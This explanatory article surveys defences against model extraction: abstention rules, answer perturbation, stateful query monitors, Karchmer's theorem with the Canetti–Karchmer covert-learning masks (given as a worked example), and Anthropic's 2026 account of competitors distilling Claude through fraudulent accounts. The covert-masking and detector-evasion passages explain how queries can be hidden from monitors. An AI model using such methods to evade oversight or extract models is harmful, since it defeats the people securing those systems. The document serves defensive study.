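The general result depends on two properties of the classifier. One is the VC dimension, *d*, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs the family can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds on a line, because no threshold can accept a high score and reject a lower one, and 3 for straight lines in a plane.

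The disagreement coefficient, *θ*, measures how slowly labels rule out wrong candidates. For any share *r*, some candidates disagree with the true classifier on at most *r* of the queries, and a possibly larger share of queries has at least one of these candidates disagreeing with it. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that larger share to *r*, for any *r* not smaller than the learner's target error *ε*. For threshold classifiers that are wrong on at most 1% of queries, all the errors fall within a region containing 2% of queries, so *θ* is 2. In the worst case *θ* is 1/*ε*, because the nearly correct candidates are wrong on different queries and their errors together cover all queries.

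Let *α* be the share of queries that the platform leaves unanswered. Up to constants and smaller factors, Gaikwad gives the number of queries a learner needs as:

- *dθ* log(1/*ε*)/(1 − *α*) if the platform abstains at random
- *d* log(1/*ε*) if it abstains near the boundary

In the worst case, the first rate is of order *d*/*ε*, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a target error of 1%, 1/*ε* is 100, while log(1/*ε*) is less than 5. For linear classifiers whose inputs follow a bell curve or a similar distribution, *θ* is small and the two rates are about the same, so a platform with such a classifier loses little to learners by abstaining near the boundary.

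Abstaining near the rejected scores can help a learner, as a different fraud filter shows. Suppose it rejects only scores in a range 0.01 wide and accepts all others. An acceptance reveals almost nothing about where the range is, so a learner may need about 100 labels to find it, or about 143 queries if the filter abstains on 30% of them at random. If the filter instead uses the same share of abstentions on scores near the range, they cover an interval 0.3 wide. At least one of the queries 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 must fall in that interval, and ten more queries locate both of its edges to within 0.01.

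Gaikwad's theorem does not cover this example, because it requires the abstention band to be about as narrow as the target error. With evenly spread scores and a target of 1%, the platform would abstain on about 1% of queries, not 30%. In a wider band, a learner can stop making progress because every query inside it produces the same response. The learner can avoid this by searching for the band's edges, but only if they are sharp and at an exact distance from the boundary. As Gaikwad notes, a large abstention budget can therefore limit how precisely a learner locates the boundary. A platform that blurred the edges of a wide band would have some protection against both adversaries, but it would leave many honest queries unanswered.

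The proof that the two rates differ also has a weakness. The fast search relies on a regularity condition that guarantees known lines through the input space along which the answer changes only once. On such a line, ordinary labels halve the search range as well as abstentions do, so a learner facing random abstention could run the same search, repeat any unanswered queries, and close the gap. The proof of the slower rate avoids this by assuming that the learner rarely hits the few informative inputs, even though the model lets the learner query any input. The theorem therefore supports a gap between learners who must draw their queries from ordinary traffic and learners who can choose them. The filter with the narrow range suggests that abstentions can also help learners who choose freely, but it violates the regularity condition because its answer changes twice.

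### Mixing the two rules

Gaikwad also proves that the two rules are Blackwell-incomparable when the platform abstains on less than half of queries. This means that neither rule is at least as good a source of information as the other in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, because someone who sees only the information from one rule could not use it to reproduce the information from the other.

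When the original filter receives a query of 0.5, the random rule gives the same mix of acceptances and abstentions whether the threshold is 0.6 or 0.9. The other rule abstains if the threshold is 0.6 and accepts if it is 0.9, so no reprocessing of the random rule's responses could imitate it. Imitating the random rule from the other rule's responses would require turning each abstention near the boundary into the correct label 70% of the time without knowing which label was correct. This is impossible because it would mean printing "accept" 70% of the time and "reject" 70% of the time. Therefore, neither rule is less informative for every purpose, but this alone does not determine how many queries a learner would save.

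A platform could mix the rules by choosing one at random for each query. The table applies Gaikwad's formulas to a classifier with *d* = 3, an abstention budget of 30%, a target error of 1% and the worst possible disagreement coefficient. It sets all the unknown constants to one, so only the pattern matters.

| Share of queries under the random rule | Average queries for a gaming adversary to get an acceptance near the boundary | Queries for a learning adversary to reach 1% error |
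|---|---|---|
| 1% | 143 | 20 |
| 10% | 14 | 22 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 39 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 197 |
| 99% | 1.4 | 1,974 |

No mixture is better than another against both adversaries, and Gaikwad calls these trade-offs a Pareto frontier. An even mixture is a poor compromise, because the gaming adversary succeeds after about three queries and the learner needs only twice as many queries as under the rule that makes learning easiest. The platform gets nearly the full protection against learners only if it uses the random rule almost always. Gaikwad leaves open whether a rule that changes with the history of queries could do better than these mixtures. Such a rule could use the fact that both adversaries send an unusual number of queries near the boundary.

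### What the experiments measured

Gaikwad tested model copying on seven tasks: predicting income from census data, telling apart two handwritten digits, telling apart two kinds of clothing, and four kinds of text classification. The model under attack was always a logistic regression, which has a flat decision boundary. The copier sent random queries and trained another logistic regression on the responses. Each response was either a label alone or a label with a counterfactual, the nearest input on the other side of the boundary.

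Counterfactuals reduced the number of queries needed for a copy with 2% error by a factor of 200 on two of the text tasks, judging sentiment and detecting toxic comments, and by a factor of about 5 to 40 on the other tasks. The 200-fold saving is relative to random queries that returned only labels, although the paper's abstract describes it as relative to a published method. Gaikwad tested that method, ActiveThief, only on the income task. ActiveThief chooses the queries its copy is least certain about. After 1,000 queries, the copy's error was 2.4% with random queries, 0.6% with ActiveThief and 0.1% with counterfactuals.

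None of these copying experiments used abstentions, and a counterfactual reveals far more than an abstention does. If the boundary is flat, the nearest point on the other side lies straight across it, so a copier could work out the boundary's position and direction from a single query and its counterfactual. The results are a good reason to be careful with counterfactual explanations, but they do not measure the danger of abstaining near the boundary.

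A separate test simulated the gaming adversary on two of the tasks, with up to 50 queries in each of 200 trials. The adversary always succeeded when the platform abstained on 30% of queries at random, and never succeeded when the platform abstained near the boundary. But the second rule covered far more inputs, about 90% of those available. These included every input the adversary was allowed to use, so it could not have succeeded.

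### Refusals that reveal nothing

Database privacy researchers found much earlier that refusing to answer a query can itself reveal information. Suppose a database reports that three people's salaries add up to 15, then refuses to give the highest one because the answer would expose somebody's salary. If the highest were 7, the answer would not show who earned it or how the other two divided the remaining 8. The answer would expose someone only if the highest were 5, because all three people would then earn 5. The refusal therefore reveals all three salaries.

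Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a way to prevent this. The database decides whether to refuse using only the queries and the earlier answers, which the user already knows. The user could therefore have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. However, the database has to refuse more often. In the example, it must refuse to give the highest salary whatever that salary is, because for all the user knows it could be 5.

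Random abstention meets this standard because the draw does not depend on the boundary. A fraud filter could also meet it by announcing that all scores between 0.45 and 0.75 go to review and keeping secret where in that range the threshold lies. A learner could not narrow the range any further, and a gaming adversary could not get an acceptance inside it. However, the announcement reveals the range, and honest users lose 30% of their answers.

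### Altering answers instead of withholding them

A platform can also answer every query but make some answers wrong or less exact. Gaikwad's model rules this out by requiring true labels. One such defence, the boundary differentially private layer, flips labels near the boundary with a probability close to one half. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) analyses an idealised version. If 40% of queries fall in the region where the platform flips labels, honest users get a wrong answer 20% of the time. A copier who only fits the labels cannot tell the true model from one that is wrong throughout the region, so the copier's average error is also 20%. In published tests of the defence, both error rates approached this level as the number of queries from the copier rose to 20,000.

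This trade-off is bad for honest users, who lose as much accuracy as the copier and can't tell which answers are wrong. If the model abstained, they would at least know to look elsewhere. Flipping labels evenly over all inputs is even worse. Xian and colleagues show that a copier with enough queries can still recover the model exactly as long as most answers are correct, while honest users keep getting wrong answers.

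Flipped labels can also reveal the boundary. If the platform decides at random whether to flip the label each time it receives a query, a user who repeats a query near the boundary will see the label change, which reveals the region just as an abstention would. The platform therefore has to repeat its first answer, as it must with noisy explanations. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) reports an attack that defeats the defence when the platform does not repeat its answer.

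*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) compares defences by how much they harm a copied model for a given loss to honest users, measured as the average difference between the altered answer and the true one. Its main finding is that independent noise is a poor defence because a copier can average it out. Suppose the model is a simple formula that predicts a number, and the noise gives honest users an average squared error of 0.25. After 100 queries, the copy's error is on the order of 0.25/100, or 0.0025. If the platform instead adds 0.5 to every answer, honest users face the same average squared error, but the copy inherits all of it.

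Altering answers to counter a particular method of copying can harm the copy more than the honest user. Wang and colleagues tested this on a hate-speech detector trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to make a copy with 85% accuracy. At an assumed one cent per query or labelled comment, those queries would cost $10, compared with over $1,000 for the original training data. Shuffling some answers at random barely slowed the copying. A defence called Misleading Shift was much more effective. It moves every answer towards the most common class among the user's queries, and the resulting copies labelled almost every comment the same way.

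An honest moderator would also send mostly normal comments, so the same defence would make toxic ones look safer than they are. Because the shift is constant, a copier with some correctly labelled comments might be able to estimate and subtract it. The defence may therefore fail against copiers who try to undo it, even if it works on those who accept the answers as given.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested defences against such copiers in *ModelGuard*. Their image classifiers return a confidence score for every class, and ModelGuard changes these scores without changing the top label. Its stronger version groups similar sets of scores and returns one representative set for each group. It also gives the same answer whenever a query is repeated. A copier can at best guess the average of the group. By contrast, an earlier defence, MAD, reduced a copy's accuracy from 83% to 66% on one dataset,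 but accuracy returned to almost 83% when the copier first estimated the original scores.

The experiments also included a defence that withholds all scores and returns only the top label. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy that any attack achieved.

| Dataset | Original model | Copy, no defence | Copy, top label only | Copy, ModelGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
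| CUB200 (birds) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR10 (10 classes) | 93.7% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

Altering the scores and withholding them gave about the same protection. Both worked best when the classifier distinguished 200 kinds of bird, and did little when it had only ten classes, because the top label alone was then enough to train a good copy. If a classifier only accepts or rejects, ModelGuard would have no scores to alter, so the platform would have to withhold answers or give false ones.

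Honest users who need only the top label lose nothing under either defence, but those who use the scores do better with ModelGuard. For example, a user may want to detect images that belong to none of the classes, which usually get a low top score. Tang and colleagues measured how often an image that belongs to one of the classes gets a higher top score than one that doesn't. With only the top label, the rate was 50%, no better than guessing. With ModelGuard, it was at least 70% in most cases at the setting used in the table, and at least 80% when the platform altered the scores somewhat less, though this also made the model easier to copy.

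## What the pattern of a user's queries can reveal

A learner who finds a fraud filter's threshold by repeatedly halving the search range sends queries in a recognizable pattern. If the threshold is 0.6, the queries are 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and each step is half as long as the one before. A bank's real transactions don't follow this pattern. A platform can detect the difference with a stateful monitor, which judges each query together with earlier ones. Some monitors test whether a user's queries are spread out differently from ordinary ones, while others look for runs of near-identical queries.

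### Distances between queries

Early methods of copying an image classifier often generated most of their queries by slightly altering a few real pictures. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first general detector of model extraction, which relies on this pattern. The detector stores each user's queries and measures how far each new one is from the nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. It assumes that distances between natural pictures, which differ irregularly, roughly follow a bell curve, while distances between altered pictures cluster around the size of the alteration.

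PRADA's score is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 when a set of numbers follows a bell curve and lower when it doesn't. The platform flags users whose score falls below a threshold. Suppose an honest user's last five distances are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, which gives a score of 0.99. A copier sends one new picture at a distance of 12 and then four variants at a distance of 2 each, which gives 0.55. A threshold of 0.9 would separate the two, although a real detector should wait for many more queries.

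In their tests, Juuti and colleagues' detector, PRADA, caught every earlier extraction attack with no false positives. But attackers soon stopped altering pictures. The KnockoffNets attack sends real photographs from another collection, and these differ from one another as irregularly as an honest user's do. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated this attack by sending pictures of clothing to a model that reads handwritten digits, and everyday photographs to a model trained on a different set of everyday photographs. It concluded that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting KnockoffNets and two later attacks that need no real pictures.

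A platform can respond by checking what the pictures show as well as how much they differ from one another. It trains a second model to recognise pictures unrelated to the first model's task, such as holiday photographs sent to a skin lesion classifier. This catches people who try to copy the model using whatever pictures they have, but not those who collect pictures of skin. It also flags honest users who upload the wrong folder.

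### Near-identical queries

Similarity detectors are designed to catch malicious users who are searching for an input that the model misclassifies. Such a user might start with a picture that the model labels correctly, change a few pixels, see how the answer changes, and repeat this thousands of times. The detector converts each query into a short list of numbers, called features, so that two versions of the same picture are close together. It keeps recent queries in a buffer and flags a new query if the distance between its features and those of a stored query is below a threshold.

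Raising the threshold catches more malicious searches but also flags more honest users, such as someone who sends successive frames from a security camera. Suppose the distance from an honest query to the nearest stored one is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the steps of a malicious search are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A threshold of 1 then flags 1% of honest queries and 10% of malicious ones. After 1,000 queries each, the honest user has about 10 flags and the malicious user about 100, so the platform can easily distinguish them. If the malicious user takes steps of up to 50, the search gets only about 20 flags, but larger steps reveal less about where the model goes wrong.

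Platforms usually choose the features and the threshold by trial and error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves upper bounds on the detection rate at a given false positive rate for a broad class of feature extractors. It also analyses how the trade-off between detection and false positives affects whether an attacker's search converges on the input the attacker wants.

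A simpler bound applies to every detector, whatever it measures. Let *D* be the share of malicious users it flags and *F* the share of honest ones. Then

*D* ≤ *F* + Δ

where Δ measures how differently the two types behave. It is the largest gap, over all the patterns a detector could look for, between the probability that a malicious user shows the pattern and the probability that an honest one does. If malicious users send a suspicious query 11% of the time and honest users 10% of the time, Δ is one percentage point for a single query. A detector with a 1% false positive rate could then catch at most 2% of malicious users on their first query. Δ grows with the number of queries, which is why a stateful monitor can do better than a filter that judges each query alone.

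The bound holds even for a detector with unlimited computing power. A real detector has to find the pattern in a reasonable time, so a malicious user can go unnoticed without behaving exactly like an honest one, as long as the difference would take too much computation to detect.

### Complete and sound defences

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) turned this idea into a theorem. An observational defence tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a user's queries, as PRADA does. It is complete if honest users can use the model freely, and sound if it catches users who are trying to extract the model and stops them.

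A defence with both properties could provide real security. Some models are easy to copy with well-chosen queries but apparently very hard to copy from random examples. If a defence admitted only users whose queries were no more informative than random examples, these models would be just as hard to copy through queries. Karchmer showed that existing defences can be understood this way, and that the argument gives a proof of security if copying from random examples really is hard.

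Decision trees are a good candidate for such a model. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about the input, where each answer leads to another question or to a "leaf" that gives the label. The best known general method for learning a tree with *N* features and up to *N* leaves from random examples takes roughly *N*^(log *N*) steps, or about 10³⁰ for 1,000 features. Vardi (2026) proved in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* that, if a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as most researchers believe, no method can do this in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *N*. This result applies to learners that must handle inputs from any distribution. Learning from uniformly random inputs might be easier, but nobody has found a polynomial-time method for that either.

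Karchmer's main theorem is that if a polynomial-size decision tree can compute the platform's model, no efficient observational defence with a basic form of completeness is sound, unless a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN) is easier than cryptographers assume. "Polynomial-size" means that the number of leaves grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features, and "efficient" means that the detector runs in polynomial time. The proof constructs an attack that gets past every such defence. The copier does not need to know how the defence works and can write all the queries in advance.

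### Learning parity with noise

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the secret is 101, so the label of a three-bit input is the parity of its first and third bits. The inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0.

Someone who sees these inputs and labels can work out the secret. The inputs 110 and 111 differ only in the third bit and have different labels, so the third bit counts. The label of 011 then shows that the second bit doesn't count, and the label of 110 shows that the first does, so the secret is 101. But if the label of 111 is wrongly given as 1, the same reasoning gives 010, which is wrong in every position.

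In LPN, the secret has *n* bits and each label is wrong with a fixed probability. A solver could take *n* examples, assume all their labels are right, and solve for the secret as above. But if the secret has 1,000 bits and each label has a one in eight chance of being wrong, the chance that all the labels are right is about 1 in 10⁵⁸. Trying every possible secret would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. The best known methods for large *n* take roughly 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps, which is fewer but still far too many for long secrets.

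In a second form of the problem, which matters more here, the solver only has to tell the noisy labels from random bits. This is about as hard as finding the secret, because a method for either can be converted into a method for the other in polynomial time. Anyone who does not know the secret and cannot solve LPN therefore cannot tell noisy parities from random bits.

### How a copier hides the queries that matter

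In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) used this property to hide what a learner is asking. One of their examples is a drug company that pays an outside laboratory to test compounds but does not want the laboratory to find out which theory the tests check. Someone copying a model similarly does not want the platform to find out what their queries are for.

Their simplest construction deals with a model that is itself a parity. Suppose it returns the parity of the first and third of four features, so its secret is 1010. The copier wants to know whether the first feature counts. The obvious query is 1000, with that feature on and all the others off, but a series of queries like this would give the copier away. The copier therefore masks it:

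1. The copier sends the random queries 0110 and 1101, and the model answers 1 to both.
2. The copier adds these queries position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, to get 1011. It then flips a randomly chosen bit, here the second, to get 1111.
3. It adds the query it really wants to ask, 1000, and sends the result, 0111. The model answers 1.
4. It adds the answers to the two random queries, 1 + 1 = 0, and then adds this to the answer to the masked query. The result is 1, so the first feature counts.

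The last step works because the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities, so the answers to the random queries cancel the mask. The flipped bit didn't change the result here because the model ignores the second feature. Flipping the first or third would have made the result wrong. In the full construction, the model's answers are also sometimes wrong, and for a long parity the copier recovers the right answer only about 50.9% of the time, so it has to repeat each hidden query with new masks and take the majority answer. About 16,000 repetitions are enough for 99% confidence.

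A platform that saw only these three queries could guess what the copier had done. In the real construction, the copier sends hundreds or thousands of random queries and adds up a secret selection of them to form the mask. Each bit of the mask is the parity of the selected queries' bits in that position, occasionally flipped. This makes each mask bit an LPN label and the selection the LPN secret, so a detector that could tell the masked queries from random ones would also solve LPN.

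Decision trees take more work to copy because a tree is not a parity, but a weighted combination of parities, each over only a few features, approximates a small tree well. The copier uses masked queries to find which parities tend to agree with the model's answers. It can't recover the answer to any single hidden query this way, so it combines many queries statistically. The copy's error is at most four times that of the best tree of the chosen size, plus a margin that the copier can make as small as it likes. If the model is itself a tree of that size, the best tree makes no errors, so the copy's error is at most the margin.

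Canetti and Karchmer define covertness using an imaginary forger who has some random examples of the model's answers but cannot query the model and does not know what the learner wants. The learner is covert if the forger can produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one. Such an observer then learns nothing from the real record beyond what it could have worked out from random examples.

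Karchmer's theorem covers every efficient detector, including those that nobody has invented yet. Any such detector flags the covert copier almost exactly as often as it flags a user who sends random queries. If the platform must serve that user to be complete, it also serves the copier, who then obtains a copy of the model.

A covert copier can detect false answers from the platform if it already has some random examples with correct labels. Canetti and Karchmer give a second construction for this case, in which the learner alternates at random between learning and testing. In a test, it sends inputs whose labels it knows and checks the answers, and it stops if a test fails. The platform cannot tell the tests from the other queries, so it cannot falsify only the answers the learner would learn from. False answers still protect the model, because the learner leaves without a copy. But the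 platform must also give false answers to random queries, some of which may come from honest users.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The theorem depends on the assumption that LPN is hard. For decision trees, Canetti and Karchmer assume roughly that no method finds an *n*-bit secret in 2^(*c*√*n*) steps for any constant *c* when a fixed share of the labels are wrong. This assumption is stronger than the one they need for parities.

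In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refuted another well-known assumption about hard problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes/no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve at most three variables each, and held that the time needed grows like 2^(*δn*) for some fixed *δ* above zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new algorithms take 2^(*O*(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*)) steps, and propose returning to an older hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only algorithms that take 2^(*n*^(1−*ε*)) steps for some fixed *ε* above zero. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent grows almost as fast as *n*.

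The new algorithms don't threaten the assumption about LPN either. Suppose *n* is a million and every unknown constant is one. The new algorithms' exponent is then about 700,000, compared with about 70,000 for the best known LPN methods, and √*n* is 1,000. Even if the new algorithms could be applied to LPN without any loss, they would be slower than the methods cryptographers already allow for, and far too slow to break the assumption.

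Applying them would also be inefficient, because an algorithm for 3-SAT requires the problem to be rewritten as conditions on at most three variables each. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that if rewriting a problem of size *n* takes about *n* log *n* variables, the new algorithms no longer solve it in subexponential time. An LPN label is the parity of about half the secret's bits, and the usual way to split a long parity into short conditions adds a variable for each step of the sum. With *n* labels, this makes about *n*²/2 variables, or 500,000 for a secret of 1,000 bits, so trying every secret would be quicker.

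The new algorithms also don't help with problems of a practical size. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable. They found that the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every possibility only if the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits.

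The refutation is still a reason to be less confident about LPN. Researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis mainly because nobody had found a fast enough algorithm, and the evidence that LPN is hard is of the same kind. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a central open question whether the hardness of LPN can be based on the worst-case hardness of a problem, as it is for the related problem that Vardi relies on. A new algorithm for LPN could therefore appear without contradicting anything else that cryptographers believe.

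If LPN turned out to be easy enough to expose the masks, platforms would not necessarily benefit. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) notes that covert learning only makes sense when random examples are not enough to learn the model. If they were enough, a copier could send random queries and have nothing to hide. Platforms would therefore benefit only if decision trees remained hard to learn from random examples.

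### What it would cost to copy a model covertly

An algorithm can count as efficient in this theory and still need an impractical number of queries. In Canetti and Karchmer's algorithm for trees, the number of queries grows at least as fast as *n*^4.8/(100*τ*²), where *n* here is the number of features and *τ* is the strength of the weakest parity that the copier needs to find. With 100 features and a *τ* of 0.1, this is about 4.6 billion, and several other factors make the total larger. The copying campaign that Lee simulated has twelve accounts, each sending about 130 requests a day, so it would take about 8,000 years to send 4.6 billion queries.

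A limit on the number of queries would therefore stop this attack long before a detector was needed. Someone may find a covert method that needs fewer queries, but Anand and colleagues, including Karchmer, report that the field has produced few new algorithms since 2021. They suggest the definition may be too demanding.

Limits work much less well against a copier who doesn't have to hide. *OML* (2024), which proposes ways for owners to keep control of models they distribute, uses learning theory to calculate how many answers an owner can safely give. If the copier receives random examples, the limit is on the order of (*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*², where *d* is the model's complexity, *ε* the copy's error and *δ* the chance that the copier fails. If *d* is 100, the error is 1% and the chance of failure is 5%, the limit is about a million answers, ignoring constants.

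Someone copying a linear classifier with well-chosen queries needs only on the order of *d* log(1/*ε*) of them, as in Gaikwad's analysis, or about 460 with the same figures. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) shows that randomising the answers raises this number only by a logarithmic factor. A platform that set a limit of 460 queries would lose many of its honest users, but it might be able to set one of 100,000.

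A detector is useful in this situation even if nobody can prove it sound. If copiers must choose between obvious queries, which the detector flags, and random-looking ones, which are inefficient, a limit of 100,000 queries may be enough. The theorem shows that a copier can in principle avoid this choice, at least for decision trees, but not that it can do so with few queries.

### Honest users who do not send random queries

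The attack's queries resemble those of users who send random inputs, and few platforms have such users. Suppose a bank's model takes 100 yes/no facts about a customer. In a masked query, each fact is true half the time, independently of the others, so many queries would describe customers who are both under 18 and retired. The bank could reject all of these without losing an honest user. Masked queries to an image classifier would look like static, and those to a chatbot would be gibberish.

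Karchmer extended the attack to inputs whose features have different frequencies, so that only a few of the imaginary customers would be under 18. But the features must still be independent, so some customers would be both under 18 and retired. The extension also works only for models that depend on few features, about ten out of 1,000. To hide among real customers, an attacker would need masks that match all the correlations among real customers' features, which Karchmer's result does not provide.

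The theorem also does not directly cover the image classifiers and language models that copiers mostly want. It does rule out a universal guarantee, because a defence that worked for every kind of model would have to work for small decision trees on random inputs. A designer who wants a proof of security must therefore make some assumption about the model or about how honest users behave. It is hard to say what an ordinary query to a language model looks like, since honest users send everything from poems to error logs. A copier can also train on the answers to ordinary-looking questions, without needing masks.

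Karchmer's definition of an observational defence covers the distribution of the queries but leaves out other information a platform has, such as the payment card, device and internet address, which are important signals in real copying campaigns. The covert copier's masks also do not hide the number of queries, so the copier would still need many accounts that the platform cannot link.

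## Large-scale copying of Claude through fraudulent accounts

Companies that copy language models have obtained the many accounts that Karchmer's covert copier would need, and have mostly copied the models without disguising their queries. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, accused three Chinese competitors of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, each a query and its answer.

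### From solving equations to collecting answers

Early model extraction needed few queries because the models were simple. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models using the confidence scores that prediction services returned, a method that Gaikwad calls equation-solving extraction. Suppose a bank's model is a logistic regression with two features, so the logarithm of the odds it gives is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. The model returns 50% when both features are 0, 73% when only the first is 1, and 27% when only the second is 1. The log odds are then about 0, 1 and −1, so the copier can work out the whole model from three queries, with *b* = 0, *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1.

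Neural networks have too many parameters for this, so copiers train their own network on the answers. Some attacks, like KnockoffNets, send real photographs. Others use a second network to generate the queries and need a great many of them. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) allowed such copiers 20 million queries against an image classifier with ten classes and 200 million against one with 100.

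Even the smaller number is more than the three laboratories together sent to Claude, a far more complicated model. But the laboratories already had capable models and wanted to improve them in particular areas, and an answer from Claude contains much more than a label. A laboratory can train its model directly on the answer. It can also have Claude write practice problems for its model or grade the model's attempts.

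### What the three laboratories wanted

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive queries | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, agents that operate a computer | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
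| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic examined request metadata, which is the information sent with a query apart from its text, and compared internet addresses. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

To obtain reasoning, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer in some prompts and asked it to imagine and write out the thinking behind that answer step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the working text that a model produces before its answer. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still copying Claude. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

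Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect copying and prompts that draw out Claude's reasoning, and tools to find coordinated accounts. It also uses behavioural fingerprinting, which identifies an operator by habits that persist across accounts. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most often, so honest students and start-ups now have to pass the same checks.

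### Why the number of exchanges per account reveals little

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. The honest power user in Lee's simulation sends about 125 requests a day and would pass 670 within a week. Use also varied widely between accounts. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if there were 500, they averaged about 6,800 exchanges each.

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that looks harmless alone, in which the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete, transparent reasoning. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of this prompt tens of thousands of times. If 300 accounts sent 30,000 variations, the average would be 100 per account, which would be unremarkable for someone who analyses data for a living.

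Suppose all 100 of a copier's accounts send this prompt and 10,000 honest accounts send something similar. A matching account then has only about a 1% chance of belonging to the copier. The platform next checks which of the matching accounts share a payment card with at least 20 others registered under different names. If 90 of the copier's accounts and ten honest ones do, an account in this group has a 90% chance of belonging to the copier.

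A link between accounts is not suspicious in itself. A company that buys 50 subscriptions for its analysts will pay for them with one card, connect from one office and perhaps give everyone the same template. A copier hides the connection by registering the accounts under unrelated names, which the company has no reason to do.

### Telling a copier from a researcher running an evaluation

Lee warns that a genuine researcher can look like someone copying the model. A researcher testing a model may send thousands of questions in one format, at regular intervals, overnight. In Lee's simulated profiles, a copying account sends 95% of its traffic through the API, compared with 25% for a power user. Its queries are also more alike in structure than the power user's, and it moves into new subjects more than twice as fast. An evaluation with questions on many subjects would resemble the copying account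 on all these measures.

The two differ more in how their accounts relate to one another and in what happens over time.

| Evidence | Copying campaign | Researcher's evaluation | What another platform could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Accounts under unrelated names divide up the work and replace one another | One account, or several that an institution declares | Whether similar groups appear on its own service at the same times |
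| Payment and network | Shared cards, disposable emails, proxies | The institution's own card and network | Whether the same cards or addresses appear in its records |
| Repetition | One template with a continuing supply of new questions | One template with a fixed set of questions, often public | Whether it has received the same template |
| Coverage | Concentrates on abilities worth training | Covers what the test measures, then stops | Only the part of the campaign that it receives |

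Evaluators also hurry to test new releases, so MiniMax's quick switch to a new model would not distinguish it from an evaluator. But an evaluator would send the new model the same questions it had sent the old one, to make the results comparable, and then stop.

A careful copier can weaken most of this evidence. In Lee's simulation, the most sophisticated operators give almost every account its own address and device. They also create their accounts well before the copying starts, because creating them close together is a clue. Repetitive queries are no more reliable as evidence, because copiers work in different ways. Lee distinguishes campaigns that go through a model's knowledge subject by subject from those that record how it carries out long tasks with tools. Queries in the second kind hardly vary.

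### Doubts about attribution, scale and motive

None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, but this threat concerns American policy and does not address the evidence.

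Outsiders cannot properly check the evidence in Anthropic's February report because it describes the addresses, account records and metadata without publishing them. Metadata that matches a laboratory's researcher is good evidence that the researcher used the account, but weaker evidence that the laboratory trained a model on the answers, since engineers at AI companies also want help with ordinary programming. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are hard to explain as ordinary programming work, which makes up for much of this weakness. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total, are easier to explain that way, so the case against it depends more on the content of the prompts.

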